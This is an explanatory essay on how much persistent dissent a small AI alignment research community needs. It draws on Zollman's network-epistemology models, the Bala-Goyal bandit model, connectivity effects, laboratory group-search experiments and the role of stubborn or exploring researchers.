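# How Much Persistent Dissent a Small, Pre-Paradigmatic AI Alignment Research Community Needs

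## The question and the basic model

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people want. Its researchers disagree about which approaches can work, and some approaches attract many researchers while others attract few or none. Economists and philosophers of science have studied how many researchers in a community should keep working against the prevailing view, and for how long. They have mostly studied research communities in general, by simulating researchers who test rival options and share their results with one another. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), calls the wider field network epistemology, the study of how the pattern of contacts between people affects what they come to believe.

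### Why evidence stops when work stops

Zollman's earlier paper, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), gives an example that illustrates most of the problem. Four medical researchers consider a new treatment that may be better or worse than the established one. They put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two above one half try the new treatment, and the other two stay with the old. The new treatment is in fact better, but both trials come out slightly against it. Such a result has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four researchers hear both results and update their beliefs on this evidence by Bayes' rule. Their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody is now above one half, so nobody tries the new treatment again, and no later result can correct the two misleading ones.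 Two misleading results are not unusual, since their probability is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16.

None of the four researchers has reasoned badly. Zollman points out that the loss depends on two features of their situation. First, the researchers must gather their own evidence, whereas passive observers would receive it whatever they believed. Second, work on the old treatment gives no information about the new one. If either feature is missing, for instance because outsiders keep producing data on the abandoned treatment, the community can still recover.

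If the most optimistic of the four had seen only her own result, she would have ended at about 0.56 and run a second trial, from which the other three could have learned. Whether the community corrects its error therefore depends on whether anyone in the group is still working on the new treatment, which a theory of what one reasonable person should believe does not settle. Zollman's survey describes such exploration as a public good that individuals left to themselves may supply too little of, because the person who tries a doubtful option bears the burden while everyone shares the information.

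### What "pre-paradigmatic" means

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. The term goes back to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival ways of working, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems. Newton's *Opticks* was such an achievement in the study of light. Before Newton, one school took light to be particles coming from bodies, another took it to be a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third explained it using an emanation from the eye. Each school had its favourite observations, and each author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations because there were no standard methods or phenomena that everyone felt obliged to use or explain.

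Kuhn's more concrete case is electricity. By his account, important experimenters in the first half of the eighteenth century held almost as many views of it as there were experimenters. Some took attraction and friction as fundamental and put off studying conduction. Others began from conduction and spoke of an electrical fluid, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Because they believed in a fluid, several of them tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Kuhn thinks a person exploring at random might never have discovered it. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to win over the field, although his theory could not account for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. The profession then ignored those who kept to the older views. Franklin reported that Nollet, the most influential Continental electrician of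 the mid-century, lived to see himself the last of his sect, except for one pupil.

While schools competed, researchers collected facts almost at random and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, spent much of their energy arguing over fundamentals with other schools. Yet the evidence that ended this period came from people pursuing a theory that could barely account for the effects their rivals thought central. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn repeated his book's view that proof cannot settle a choice between theories, and that lifelong resistance to a new theory violates no scientific standard. Pirozelli (2019), in a study of Kuhn's idea of rationality, concludes that rationality alone cannot produce widespread agreement, so explaining consensus also requires social mechanisms.

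The forum post *Disagreements about Alignment* gives reasons for calling alignment pre-paradigmatic. Researchers disagree about the field's foundations, and in most sciences experiments would gradually narrow such disagreement. But alignment researchers care most about systems at least as capable as humans across a range of domains, and none existed to test when the post appeared. Some researchers held that a method that aligns weaker systems will align stronger ones. Others held that success on weaker systems is no evidence at all, and most stood somewhere in between. An optimist could therefore consider the problem solved because of an experiment that a pessimist would dismiss. The post's author does not want everyone to pursue similar research, and asks only for agreement on statements of the form "if this agenda succeeds, it will have helped".

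A field without a paradigm can still have a prevailing view, in that most people in it favour a few approaches and have dismissed others. Dissent means departing from that view.

### Dissent in belief, in speech and in pursuit

A researcher may believe that the majority is wrong, say so, or work on an approach the majority rejects, and any of these can occur without the others. Some people keep unpopular beliefs to themselves, some argue publicly for an approach they never test, and some work on approaches they expect to fail. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whose work Zollman discusses, argued that the hope of a large reward can draw scientists to theories they consider unpromising, and that this benefits the community. Evidence comes from pursuit, which means working on an approach whether or not one believes it is the best. Dissent in belief or speech adds to the evidence only if it changes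 what somebody pursues.

Dissent also varies in how long it lasts. In transient diversity, researchers pursue different approaches long enough to test them and then come to agree. Persistent dissent continues after the majority regards the question as settled. A persistent dissenter may be defending the losing theory, as Nollet did, or may be the only person still collecting data on the better one. If that last person stops, the community is in lock-in, where everyone pursues the inferior approach and nobody gathers the evidence that would show it is inferior. The four medical researchers ended in lock-in after one round.

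### The Bala-Goyal model, step by step

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal built the model behind Zollman's example to study how people learn from those around them, such as farmers choosing between an old crop and a new one. *Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal, 1996) treats this as a bandit problem, in which people repeatedly choose between options whose success rates they can learn only by trying them. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Zollman applied the model to science, and *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his version using clinicians who choose between a familiar drug and a new one.

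1. Option A succeeds with probability 0.5, and everyone knows this. Option B succeeds with probability 0.5 + e, where e is a fixed number between 0 and 0.5. The researchers know the size of e but not its direction: they think that B's rate is either 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e.
2. Each researcher starts with a random credence in B, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that B is the better option.
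3. Researchers whose credence is above 0.5 pursue B. The rest pursue A.
4. Each researcher tries the chosen option a fixed number of times and counts the successes.
5. Each researcher sees these results and those of his or her neighbours, meaning the researchers at the other end of a link in the network.
6. Each researcher updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The cut-off in the third step is 0.5 because researchers aim to do as well as possible in the current round. A researcher with credence c expects B to succeed at a rate of c(0.5 + e) + (1 − c)(0.5 − e), which simplifies to 0.5 + e(2c − 1). This is above A's rate of 0.5 exactly when c is above 0.5.

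That rule leaves out exploration, one side of what decision theorists call the explore-exploit trade-off. Exploiting means choosing the option that looks best now, and exploring means trying another to learn about it. Suppose e is 0.1 and a researcher's credence is 0.45. B then has an expected success rate of 0.49, so trying it instead of A loses one success per hundred trials on average. If B is really the better option, staying with A loses ten per hundred for as long as the mistake lasts. A far-sighted researcher might well accept the smaller loss to learn more about B. The researchers in the model never do, so they gather information about B only when it already looks better.

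The update rule is short enough to derive. Say that in one round a researcher sees s successes and f failures of option B, counting the neighbours' trials. If B is the better option, the probability of that sequence of results is (0.5 + e)^s × (0.5 − e)^f. If B is worse, it is (0.5 − e)^s × (0.5 + e)^f. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on B, which are the credence divided by one minus the credence, by the ratio of the first probability to the second:

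new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e))^(s − f)

Michalski, Serwata and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Network Epistemology*, write the exponent as 2k − n, for k successes in n trials, which is the same quantity. Only the surplus of successes over failures matters, regardless of who obtained the results or in what order. Trials of A have no effect, because A succeeds half the time whether B is better or worse.

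With e at 0.1, the fraction in the formula is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Suppose a researcher with credence 0.6 (odds of 1.5) tries B ten times and gets four successes. The exponent is −2, so the odds drop to 1.5/2.25, or about 0.67, and the credence drops to 0.4. The researcher therefore pursues A in the next round. Four or fewer successes occur about 17 per cent of the time even though B is better. If a neighbour has meanwhile had seven successes in ten tries, the combined exponent is +2 and the researcher's credence instead rises to about 0.77.

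The problem gets harder as e shrinks. When e is 0.1, moving from a credence of 0.5 to 0.99 takes 12 more successes than failures, which a community testing B can expect to reach in about 60 trials. When e is 0.001, the value behind Zollman's best-known results, it takes 1,149 more successes than failures, and the expected number of trials is around 575,000. For much of that time, the accumulated results may favor the wrong conclusion.

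### How a run ends

A run can stop in one of two ways. In the first, every researcher's credence is at or below 0.5 and everyone pursues A. Since pursuing A gives no information about B, no one's credence can change again. The model therefore makes this agreement permanent even when researchers hold it weakly, with credences of 0.49 rather than 0.01.

In the second, everyone pursues B with high credence. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, stop their runs when every credence is above 0.99, and Zollman uses 0.9999. These thresholds are conventions. The researchers are still testing B, so a long enough string of failures could drive them back to A. But if B is in fact better, the chance that a researcher's credence ever falls back to 0.5 is at most one divided by their current odds on B, or about one in a hundred at a credence of 0.99 and one in ten thousand at 0.9999.

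Dissent in the basic model is always temporary. *Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal 1998) proved that in a connected society, where a chain of links joins any two members, everyone gets the same payoff in the long run. If the options differ in payoff, everyone must therefore end up choosing the same one. Studying persistent dissent requires adding something to the model, such as researchers who distrust each other's data or whom no evidence can move.

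A finite community also cannot be sure of agreeing on the right option. Bala and Goyal argue that even the most convinced supporter of B would switch to A after some finite run of failures, and that there is some chance, however small, that every member of the community gets such a run at the start, leaving nobody on B. The size of this risk depends on e, the number of researchers and trials, and, as Zollman found, who sees whose results.

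Only researchers who pursue B produce information in this model, which matters for any lesson about dissent. Dissenters are therefore the only source of information when most researchers favour A, but contribute nothing when most favour B. The usual simulations also set B as the better option from the start. Zollman notes that if A were better, the community would be certain to settle on it eventually, because continued testing would show that B is worse. Measuring reliability as the share of runs that end in agreement on the better option therefore counts the loss of a good approach but not the effort put into a bad one.

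### What the model leaves out

Bala and Goyal made their agents short-sighted to keep the mathematics tractable and to remove any motive for strategic experimentation. Their agents also learn only from results and infer nothing from their neighbours' choices. Real researchers look ahead, which can work against exploration as well as for it. A researcher working alone has reason to keep testing a doubtful option for a while, but in a group she can wait for somebody else to test it. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Heidhues, Rady and Strack analysed a game in which the first success proves the risky option superior. They found that when everyone can see everyone's payoffs, free-riding is so severe that the group stops experimenting at the same level of belief as a single person would.

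The model also leaves out argument, since the researchers exchange counts of successes and failures but never reasons. A result can be unlucky, but nobody can show that a trial was badly designed or tested the wrong thing, so criticism cannot end lock-in. In a real field, a good paper on the flaws of an old experiment may be enough to restart work on an approach. Zollman's survey describes separate models in which people exchange arguments, and in some of them the value of communication depends on whether people are willing to share criticism of their own position.

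The last omission, disagreement about what counts as a success, bears most directly on a pre-paradigmatic field. In his 2007 paper Zollman lists three assumptions that might cause concern: that researchers learn by observing payoffs, that one option is uninformative and has a well-known success rate, and that the other has only a few possible rates, all known in advance. He thinks the first is of little concern and the other two "less innocuous", and reports that a model without those two leads to similar conclusions. For alignment, the first is probably the most worrying. On Kuhn's account, a paradigm supplies the standard by which researchers judge a proposed solution, so a field without one has no agreed way to do the counting in step four. Suppose a method for overseeing AI systems has worked on every system anyone has tried it on. A researcher who thinks such tests are informative adds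 to the exponent each time, while one who thinks they carry no information about more capable systems leaves the odds unchanged, and the two can read the same results for years without their views getting any closer.

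## Connectivity: how shared results can close a question too early

### Two unlucky batches

Suppose a researcher thinks option B succeeds either 55 or 45 per cent of the time, and gives odds of 1.5 to 1, a credence of 0.60, that the rate is 55 per cent. B is in fact the better option. She tries it ten times and gets four successes and six failures. Under the basic model's update rule, each surplus failure divides her odds by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. Her two surplus failures divide them by 1.49, which leaves her credence at 0.501, just high enough for her to keep testing B. But if she also sees that a neighbour with the same credence got four successes in ten, she divides her odds by 1.49 again, her credence falls to 0.40, and she stops testing B.

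Suppose these two belong to a group of six whose other four members already favour A. If everyone sees everyone's results, both testers take both bad batches into account and stop testing B. The other four, who started below 0.5, move further below it, so nobody is left testing B. If the six are instead arranged in a ring, where each sees only the results of the person on either side, and the two testers sit opposite each other, neither sees the other's bad batch. Both stay at 0.501 and test B again. Each will continue after that if their next ten trials bring at least five successes, which has a probability of 0.74. The chance that at least one of them is still testing B after the second round is therefore about 93 per cent.

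Before any results come in, the chance that work on B ends after one round is 13 per cent in the fully connected group and 1 per cent in the ring. The connected group stops working on B if the twenty pooled trials produce eight or fewer successes, whereas the ring stops only if each tester separately gets three or fewer in ten.

Sharing results improves each researcher's judgement but also makes their mistakes coincide. With batches of 100 trials instead of ten, a tester in the ring has about a 10 per cent chance of giving up after one round. A tester in the connected group has only about a 5 per cent chance, because she decides on twice as much evidence. But the two testers in the connected group have the same evidence and always decide alike, so the chance that both give up and the question closes is also about 5 per cent. In the ring they decide separately, and both give up only about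 1 per cent of the time.

A sparse network slows the spread of a correct view as well as a mistaken one. If both testers are lucky and get seven successes in ten, everyone in the connected group who started with a credence above 0.17 takes up B. In the ring, each of the other four hears of only one batch and takes up B only if they started above 0.31.

### Zollman's simulations

The idea that wide sharing could do harm came from a result by Bala and Goyal, which Zollman retells. They imagined infinitely many people in a line, each of whom sees the results of their immediate neighbors. Given mild assumptions about their starting beliefs, these people are certain to settle on the better option. Adding a "royal family", a few people whose results everyone sees, removes this certainty, because an unlucky run of results in the royal family can mislead everyone at once.

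Real communities are finite, and a royal family brings in both extra links and unequal influence, so it is unclear which of the two causes the harm. Zollman simulated groups of three to ten researchers to find out. In a cycle, each researcher exchanges results with two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one researcher also exchanges results with everybody else, and in a complete network every researcher exchanges results with every other. B succeeded at a rate of 0.501 against 0.5 for A, and each researcher tried the chosen option 1,000 times per round. These settings make the problem very hard, because about 46 per cent of B's batches have fewer than 500 successes and so count against the better option.

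Zollman ran each network 10,000 times. The cycle settled on B most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. With ten researchers, the cycle did so in about 97 per cent of runs and the complete network in about 89 per cent. Zollman concluded that the number of links causes the harm, not unequal influence, because the complete network has no central figure and still did worst. The complete network was the fastest to reach the right answer, taking far fewer rounds than the cycle, which was the slowest.

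Three networks are a small sample, so Zollman then simulated every possible network of three to six researchers, again 10,000 times each. Among the six-person networks, those with higher density (the share of possible links that exist, which is what connectivity means here) were less reliable, and density predicted reliability better than any other common measure. Only clustering, the extent to which a researcher's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, improved the prediction further, and more clustered networks were also less reliable. Four of the five most reliable networks were so sparse that removing any one link would have split the group in two. The fastest networks were complete or missing at most three links. Reliability across the six-person networks varied only between about 0.8 and 0.9, while the average time to success ran from a few hundred rounds to more than 1,000,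 so a small gain in reliability could require many more rounds.

Zollman compared 100 runs of the complete six-person network with 100 runs of the most reliable one. After a disappointing round for B, about four times as many people switched options in the complete network. When only one dissenter was still testing B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round. A lone dissenter produces the same amount of new evidence in either network, so the difference must come from what she already believes. In the complete network, everyone's earlier results had left her credence closer to 0.5, where one bad batch is enough to make her stop.

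Zollman concluded that researchers should be less connected when accuracy matters most, provided that some chain of links still joins them all. He favored a well-connected community when speed matters more, or when the researchers' first estimates are probably close to the truth. The figures above all come from runs in which B is the better option. When B is not better, connectivity affects only how long the community takes to settle on A.

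Rosenstock and colleagues describe a later version of the model in which Zollman dropped the assumption that researchers know the two possible success rates in advance. Each researcher instead spreads her belief over every rate from 0 to 1, and the run stops after 10,000 rounds. Sparse networks were again more reliable but slower, and Zollman found that strong starting opinions could protect a community in much the same way as having fewer links.

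### Where the effect disappears

Zollman had written that the order of the three networks stays the same whatever the parameters. Rosenstock and colleagues checked this by varying B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the batch size from 1 to 6,000 trials and the group size from 4 to 100, with at least 10,000 runs at each setting. They compared only the cycle and the complete network, reasoning that any advantage of sparse networks should show up between these two. They call the cycle's lead in reliability the Zollman effect.

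With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the effect shrinks quickly as B's success rate rises, probably because misleading batches become rare. The middle column below shows how rare, calculated directly from the binomial distribution.

| B's success rate (A's is 0.5) | Chance of fewer than 500 successes in 1,000 trials of B | Cycle's lead over the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | about 8 points |
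| 0.51 | 25% | under 2 points |
| 0.525 | 5% | none |

Smaller batches make the effect larger. When Rosenstock and colleagues held B's rate at 0.51 and reduced the number of trials per round, the cycle's lead grew because short runs of data are misleading more often. The same pattern holds for the pair of testers in the opening example. With ten trials each, the connected group closes the question after one round 12 percentage points more often than the ring does. The difference falls to about 4 points with 100 trials each and is negligible with 1,000, because both networks then almost always keep testing.

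Larger groups also need less protection from settling a question too early. At Zollman's success rate of 0.501 and 1,000 trials a round, a complete network of 100 researchers settled on the better option in 99.12 per cent of runs, and a cycle of 100 did so in every run. The complete network averaged 20 rounds, while the cycle averaged 1,977. With the cycle, a community of this size would avoid 88 errors in every 10,000 questions but take about 99 times as long to settle each one.

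The effect therefore depends on a small group, little data per round and options that are nearly equal. Each of these conditions makes it hard for the community to tell the options apart, and Rosenstock and colleagues found that connectivity mattered most in the settings where groups took longest to agree. They never saw the effect reverse. It may persist everywhere at a size too small to detect, but a sparse network only slowed learning over most of the range they explored.

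The three conditions are not equally worrying. In the model, the gap between the options determines both how hard the problem is and how much a mistake matters. When B succeeds with probability 0.501, settling on A loses one success per thousand trials, which hardly justifies waiting 1,977 rounds. The effect matters more when the options differ substantially and the data are thin for another reason, such as a few people each running a few trials. In the opening example, B is better by five successes per hundred, and the connected group still abandons it in the first round 13 per cent of the time.

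Rosenstock and colleagues treat the models as stories of what might happen in real science and call for more investigation. They say nobody has a good sense of which real communities correspond to which model settings. Since many communities may fall outside the range in which the effect occurs, they became less confident that it is important. They don't extend this doubt to Zollman's broader finding that good inquiry needs a transient diversity of beliefs, which held in all the models they discussed.

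### Whether to share less

Even where the effect is real, Rosenstock and colleagues consider cutting communication a poor remedy. Sparse networks help when good data are hard to get, so cutting communication would give researchers even less evidence when they already have little. Rosenstock and colleagues would rather share all the results and keep people from acting on them too soon. Some researchers could keep investigating both options even when one looks less promising, or the field could set a standard for how much data it needs before it accepts or drops a theory, as parts of the social sciences have begun to do after failures to replicate results.

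In the opening example, such a standard could require the fully connected group to wait for 200 pooled trials instead of 20 before judging B. The chance of dropping B at that point would then fall from 13 to 5 per cent, without anyone withholding results. The drawback is that people must sometimes continue with an option they have come to think inferior. Zollman saw avoiding this as an advantage of limited communication. In his sparse networks, all the researchers work on whatever they believe is best, and variety lasts because they see less of each other's results and so have different evidence.

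A community usually shares some but not all of its results, and it matters who shares with whom. *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 agents who each start with one piece of evidence, of known accuracy, for either the true or the false answer. The agents meet in pairs, share up to a fixed number of their best pieces of evidence, and update by Bayes' rule. No new evidence arrives, so the results don't depend on researchers abandoning an option. When agents met others regardless of opinion, a high limit on sharing worked best, and every agent reached the truth. When they mostly met agents who already agreed with them, the same high limit gave the worst outcome, a split into two opposed camps.

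Agents in this model share evidence for each side in proportion to their current belief, so those who start out wrong mostly give each other more evidence for the wrong answer. A low limit on sharing keeps them moderate enough to change their minds later. Stein and colleagues stress that some sharing was better than none on average, even in the worst case. The tendency to meet like-minded people hurt the mistaken agents much more than a higher limit helped them (standardised effects of −0.47 and 0.17). For a community with a dissenting minority, this suggests links between the camps deserve more attention than the total volume of communication. Dissenters who read mainly each other's papers may preserve a good idea, as in Zollman's sparse networks, or just a mistake.

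### Groups searching in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested related ideas by having networked groups of people search for good answers to a problem. Usually, each possible answer has a score, and players try to score highly while seeing the answers and scores of certain others. The danger resembles lock-in, since a group that converges on a fairly good answer stops learning about the other answers. But the cause differs from that in the Bala-Goyal model, where unlucky data make a good option look bad. In most of these experiments, the scores are accurate, and the group settles early because it has found a decent answer. The experiments therefore test whether sharing reduces variety and whether the loss of variety hurts, but they provide little evidence about how often misleading data will lead a group to abandon a good approach.

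*Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2005) reports an early study of this kind, in which 1,358 students in 112 groups guessed numbers between 0 and 100 for 15 rounds. A hidden function turned each guess into a score, with a little noise added. The function had either one peak or three, with one higher than the others. In some groups, everyone saw everyone else's results. The other groups used one of three networks with about the same number of links: a lattice, in which people saw only the results of those near them on a ring; a "small world", which is a ring with a few long-distance shortcuts; or a random network.

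With one peak, an average of 82 per cent of players were near the best answer over the rounds under full sharing, about the same as in the small world (80) and the random network (77), but more than in the lattice (66). With three peaks, the small world led with 67 per cent, followed by full sharing (53), the lattice (43) and the random network (40). The first player found the highest peak after an average of 3.5 rounds in the small world and 5.1 under full sharing. Having fewer links was not enough on its own to beat full sharing on the three-peak problem, since the lattice and the random network were also sparse and had lower averages.

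The journal article of the same title, *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), reports three studies and reaches a similar conclusion. Networks with local cliques did better on problems that reward broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that need less exploration. Rosenstock and colleagues cite the article as some evidence that the Zollman effect has a real-world counterpart, because it also links the benefit to difficult searches.

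Four years later, one of the same experimenters reported nearly the opposite. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 web experiments with groups of 16. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes the design: players searched a two-dimensional map for 15 rounds, and each saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The average number of steps between two players ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 across the eight networks. Groups with shorter paths earned more, even on complex maps. This contradicted a well-known simulation by Lazer and Friedman, in which networks that spread information more slowly did better on complex problems.

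Zollman's survey lists this experiment among those in which limiting information sometimes improved a group's performance, although the experiment's main result went the other way. He and colleagues reanalysed 232 of the human games and found that each extra step of average distance was associated with a payoff 4.65 points lower, a difference of nearly 8 points between the two extreme networks. The p-value is 0.010 if each game counts as a separate observation, but 0.082, above the usual 0.05 threshold, if each of the eight networks counts as one. Counting networks is arguably fairer because distance varies only between them.

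The two experiments also varied different things. Everyone in the Mason-Watts networks had exactly three neighbours, so all eight networks had 24 of the 120 possible links, far short of full sharing. The experiment compared faster and slower arrangements of the same number of links, so it did not test whether a community should have fewer. Its measure was the total payoff over all 15 rounds, which depends on how early a group finds a good answer as well as on whether it eventually finds the best one. Zollman's reliability measure counts only the final result, however late it comes. A quick but slightly less reliable network could therefore do better on the first measure and worse on the second.

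A follow-up experiment by He and colleagues gives some support to this reading. They had software agents play the same game on new maps, using two statistical search programs and OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b, with 16 copies of an agent in each group. Shorter paths raised the total payoff for both search programs, and for the language model when its copies started from random places. The advantage had disappeared in the final round for all of them, which suggests that shorter paths mostly helped the agents reach the same answers sooner. The human groups may have differed because they stayed more spread out. In 54 per cent of their choices, humans picked a spot close to one a neighbour had just tried, compared with 74 to 86 per cent for the software agents. Mason and Watts had explained their own result by people's partial and noisy copying, which preserves variety even in a fast network.

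The language model also provided an unplanned test of what happens without variety. By default, it made its first guess at the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, so all 16 members of a group usually began with the same information. On this task, starting in different places helped a group far more than the choice of network did. Adding one sentence that told the model to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, while the choice of network made a difference of less than 3 points for any of the software agents.

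*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) provides the clearest laboratory support for sparse networks from people with relevant skills. In the experiment, 180 data scientists and statisticians built predictive models by choosing which variables to include. One problem had 14 variables, which allowed 16,384 possible models. In each of eight trials, two groups of ten people (twenty each in the last trial) worked on the same problem for 15 rounds from identical starting points. One group could see the four best solutions in the whole group, while each member of the other saw the solutions of their four nearest neighbours on a ring. Each player either changed one variable or copied a solution from the screen.

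The ring groups found the better solution in all eight trials, by an average of 20 per cent. They reached the best possible model in four trials, which no fully connected group did. After one round, however, the average solution in the fully connected groups was 69 per cent better, because 64 per cent of their members had immediately copied the best one available. Those groups then made little further progress. The ring groups explored from a wider range of starting points and tried 36 per cent more distinct solutions, although they did not explore more often.

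Eight wins out of eight are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008, the lowest value this test can give with eight pairs). The more serious limit is that Brackbill and Centola built their experiment to match the assumptions of Lazer and Friedman's simulation. Whenever a player tried a change that lowered the score, the program returned the player to the earlier solution, so nobody could accept a lower score on the way to a better solution. The display in the connected groups also drew everyone's attention to the same four leaders. Brackbill and Centola say they had in mind fields where people face strong pressure to show improvement at every step, and that studies which relaxed these features had conflicting results. In their additional simulations, players sometimes moved at random to worse solutions, and the sparse network still did better.

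Zollman's survey also counts an experiment by Derex and Boyd (2016) among those in which limited information encouraged more varied behaviour and sometimes better group results. It mentions another by Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015), in which people revised their estimates after seeing those of others, and a small-world network produced smaller errors than a complete one. That task involved no search, so the smaller errors cannot have come from keeping an option under test.

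Part of the disagreement may come from what people do with the information they receive. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated group search with agents who copied their contacts in one of two ways. Networks that spread information slowly did better when agents copied the contact with the highest payoff, and fast networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts. The data scientists in Brackbill and Centola's experiment saw a leader board, which encourages copying the best performer, and the sparse groups did better, as this account would predict. The account fits Mason and Watts's result less well, because they attributed that result to imprecise copying rather than to following the majority.

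Colleagues can also do more than copy one another. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, found that simulated groups whose members use their links only to copy better performers often do worse than the same agents working alone. They therefore also let agents collaborate, combining their different perspectives to find solutions they could not otherwise have reached. Sparse networks did better when agents mainly copied, and dense ones when they mainly collaborated. Fewer links might help a dissenter who would otherwise stop work on an approach after reading everyone's disappointing results, while more links might help one who needs a colleague's technique to make the approach work. The Bala-Goyal model covers only the first case, because its researchers can share results but cannot help each other obtain them.

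## Stubbornness and exploration: when holding out helps and when it harms

A community that shares all its results can still avoid closing a question too early if some members keep testing an option after unfavorable results. In the earlier example of the fully connected group of six, the two testers of B each get four successes in ten and give up once they pool the results. One of them might instead keep testing B, for any of three reasons.

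She might update slowly because her opinion rests on a long record of earlier trials, so 20 new ones barely change it and she still thinks B is better. She might accept that B is probably worse but test it anyway to learn more about it. Or she might count her own batch, dismiss her colleague's as a fluke, and keep a credence just above 0.5 that B is better.

Each of these produces the same next batch of data on B, but their later effects differ. A slow updater counts every result, so enough evidence will persuade her. An explorer dissents only in what she works on and need not believe anything false, so she can stop as soon as the community has the data it wants. A researcher who dismisses unwelcome results doesn't learn from them, and if she dismisses every later one too, nothing her colleagues find will change her mind.

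Philosophers disagree about whether someone who disputes a claim with an equally competent colleague should move towards the colleague's view or stand firm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) points out that in science, the question is also which habit makes the group's inquiry succeed. An explorer avoids part of the dilemma because she can move her beliefs towards her colleagues' and still keep her project.

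Stubborn supporters of A also slow the group down, because they take longer to accept good results for B. But in the Bala-Goyal model, only abandoning B is irreversible. If B is the better option, its stubborn supporters can therefore prevent a permanent error, while stubborn supporters of A can only delay the right answer. If B is worse, its stubborn supporters just waste effort.

### Strong priors

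Zollman's later model represents a researcher's belief about each option's success rate as a curve called a beta distribution. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape and can be thought of as the successes and failures the researcher remembers. Her estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β). After s successes in n new trials, α becomes α + s and β becomes β + n − s. If α and β start large, the curve is narrow and new results change the estimate less.

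Zollman illustrates this with three researchers who start with the same estimate of a success rate but hold it with different strength. After seeing 8 successes in 12 trials, they estimate the rate at 0.6, 0.56 and 0.52. Starting counts of 4 successes and 4 failures, 10 and 10, and 50 and 50 would give these figures. Adding the new trials to the third researcher's starting counts, for example, gives 58 successes in 112 trials.

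Zollman then simulated groups of seven in a cycle, a wheel and a complete network. The better option succeeded with probability 0.5 and the worse one with 0.499, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round. He drew the starting values of α and β at random between 0 and a maximum, which he raised step by step. At a maximum of 4, one round of trials outweighs any researcher's starting opinion, and the cycle was the most reliable network. The results were similar at a maximum of 1,000. Near 3,000, the three networks were almost equally reliable. Beyond that their order reversed, and at the most extreme values the complete network was by far the most reliable.

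Raising the maximum only makes the researchers' estimates harder to shift. They disagree no more at the start, because the ratio α/(α + β) has the same spread whatever the maximum is. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino et al., 2024) attributes Zollman's result to wider, more uncertain priors, but the priors that protected his complete network were narrower and more certain.

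The complete network improved because a few bad batches could no longer move everyone at once. The cycle got worse for another reason: in many more runs its members had not agreed on anything after 10,000 rounds, when Zollman stopped the simulation and counted the run as a failure. A single researcher shows why agreement takes so long. Suppose she starts with counts of 1,000 successes and 6,000 failures for B, the better option, so that she puts its success rate at 0.14. Suppose also that she correctly rates A at 0.499, and that B's results come in at exactly its true rate. After N trials of B, her estimate of it is

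(1,000 + N/2) / (7,000 + N) = 0.5 − 2,500 / (7,000 + N)

This exceeds 0.499 only once N passes 2,493,000. If six colleagues test B and she sees all their results, reaching that number takes about 416 rounds. In a cycle where only one of her two neighbours tests B, it takes about 2,493 rounds, and her other neighbour may see no results for B until she switches. Three such researchers in a row would need nearly 7,500 rounds.

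Stubbornness and isolation can therefore substitute for each other, but together they keep people from hearing enough to change their minds. Zollman's term for what a community needs, "transient diversity," comes from this result. Bala and Goyal's theorem implies that a connected group will eventually settle, but the disagreement is permanent for practical purposes, because 10,000 rounds already amount to ten million trials per researcher, far more than any real field could wait for. Stubborn members are less useful in a field whose factions rarely read each other than in one where everybody reads everything.

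### Testing an option one thinks inferior

Exploration does not require strong opinions. *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) uses a model of exploration to question the common assumption that scientists do best when left alone. As Rosenstock and colleagues describe the model, eight researchers in a cycle or a complete network follow a rule called ε-greedy. Each researcher chooses the option with the higher average payoff in the results she has seen with probability 1 − ε, and the other option with probability ε. The worse option always yields 0, while the better option's payoff is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9, so it is often negative.

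When ε was low, the cycle earned more on average than the complete network, as in Zollman's earlier work, but the complete network overtook it as ε rose. Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose all eight researchers have come to think the better option is worse. The chance that at least one of them tries it in a given round is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34 per cent, if ε is 0.05, and 97 per cent if ε is 0.35. In the complete network everyone sees that trial. In the cycle, a researcher's chance of seeing such a trial is only 14 per cent at the lower ε and 73 per cent at the higher. When ε is high, variety no longer depends on researchers not knowing each other's results, and more links spread what the explorers find.

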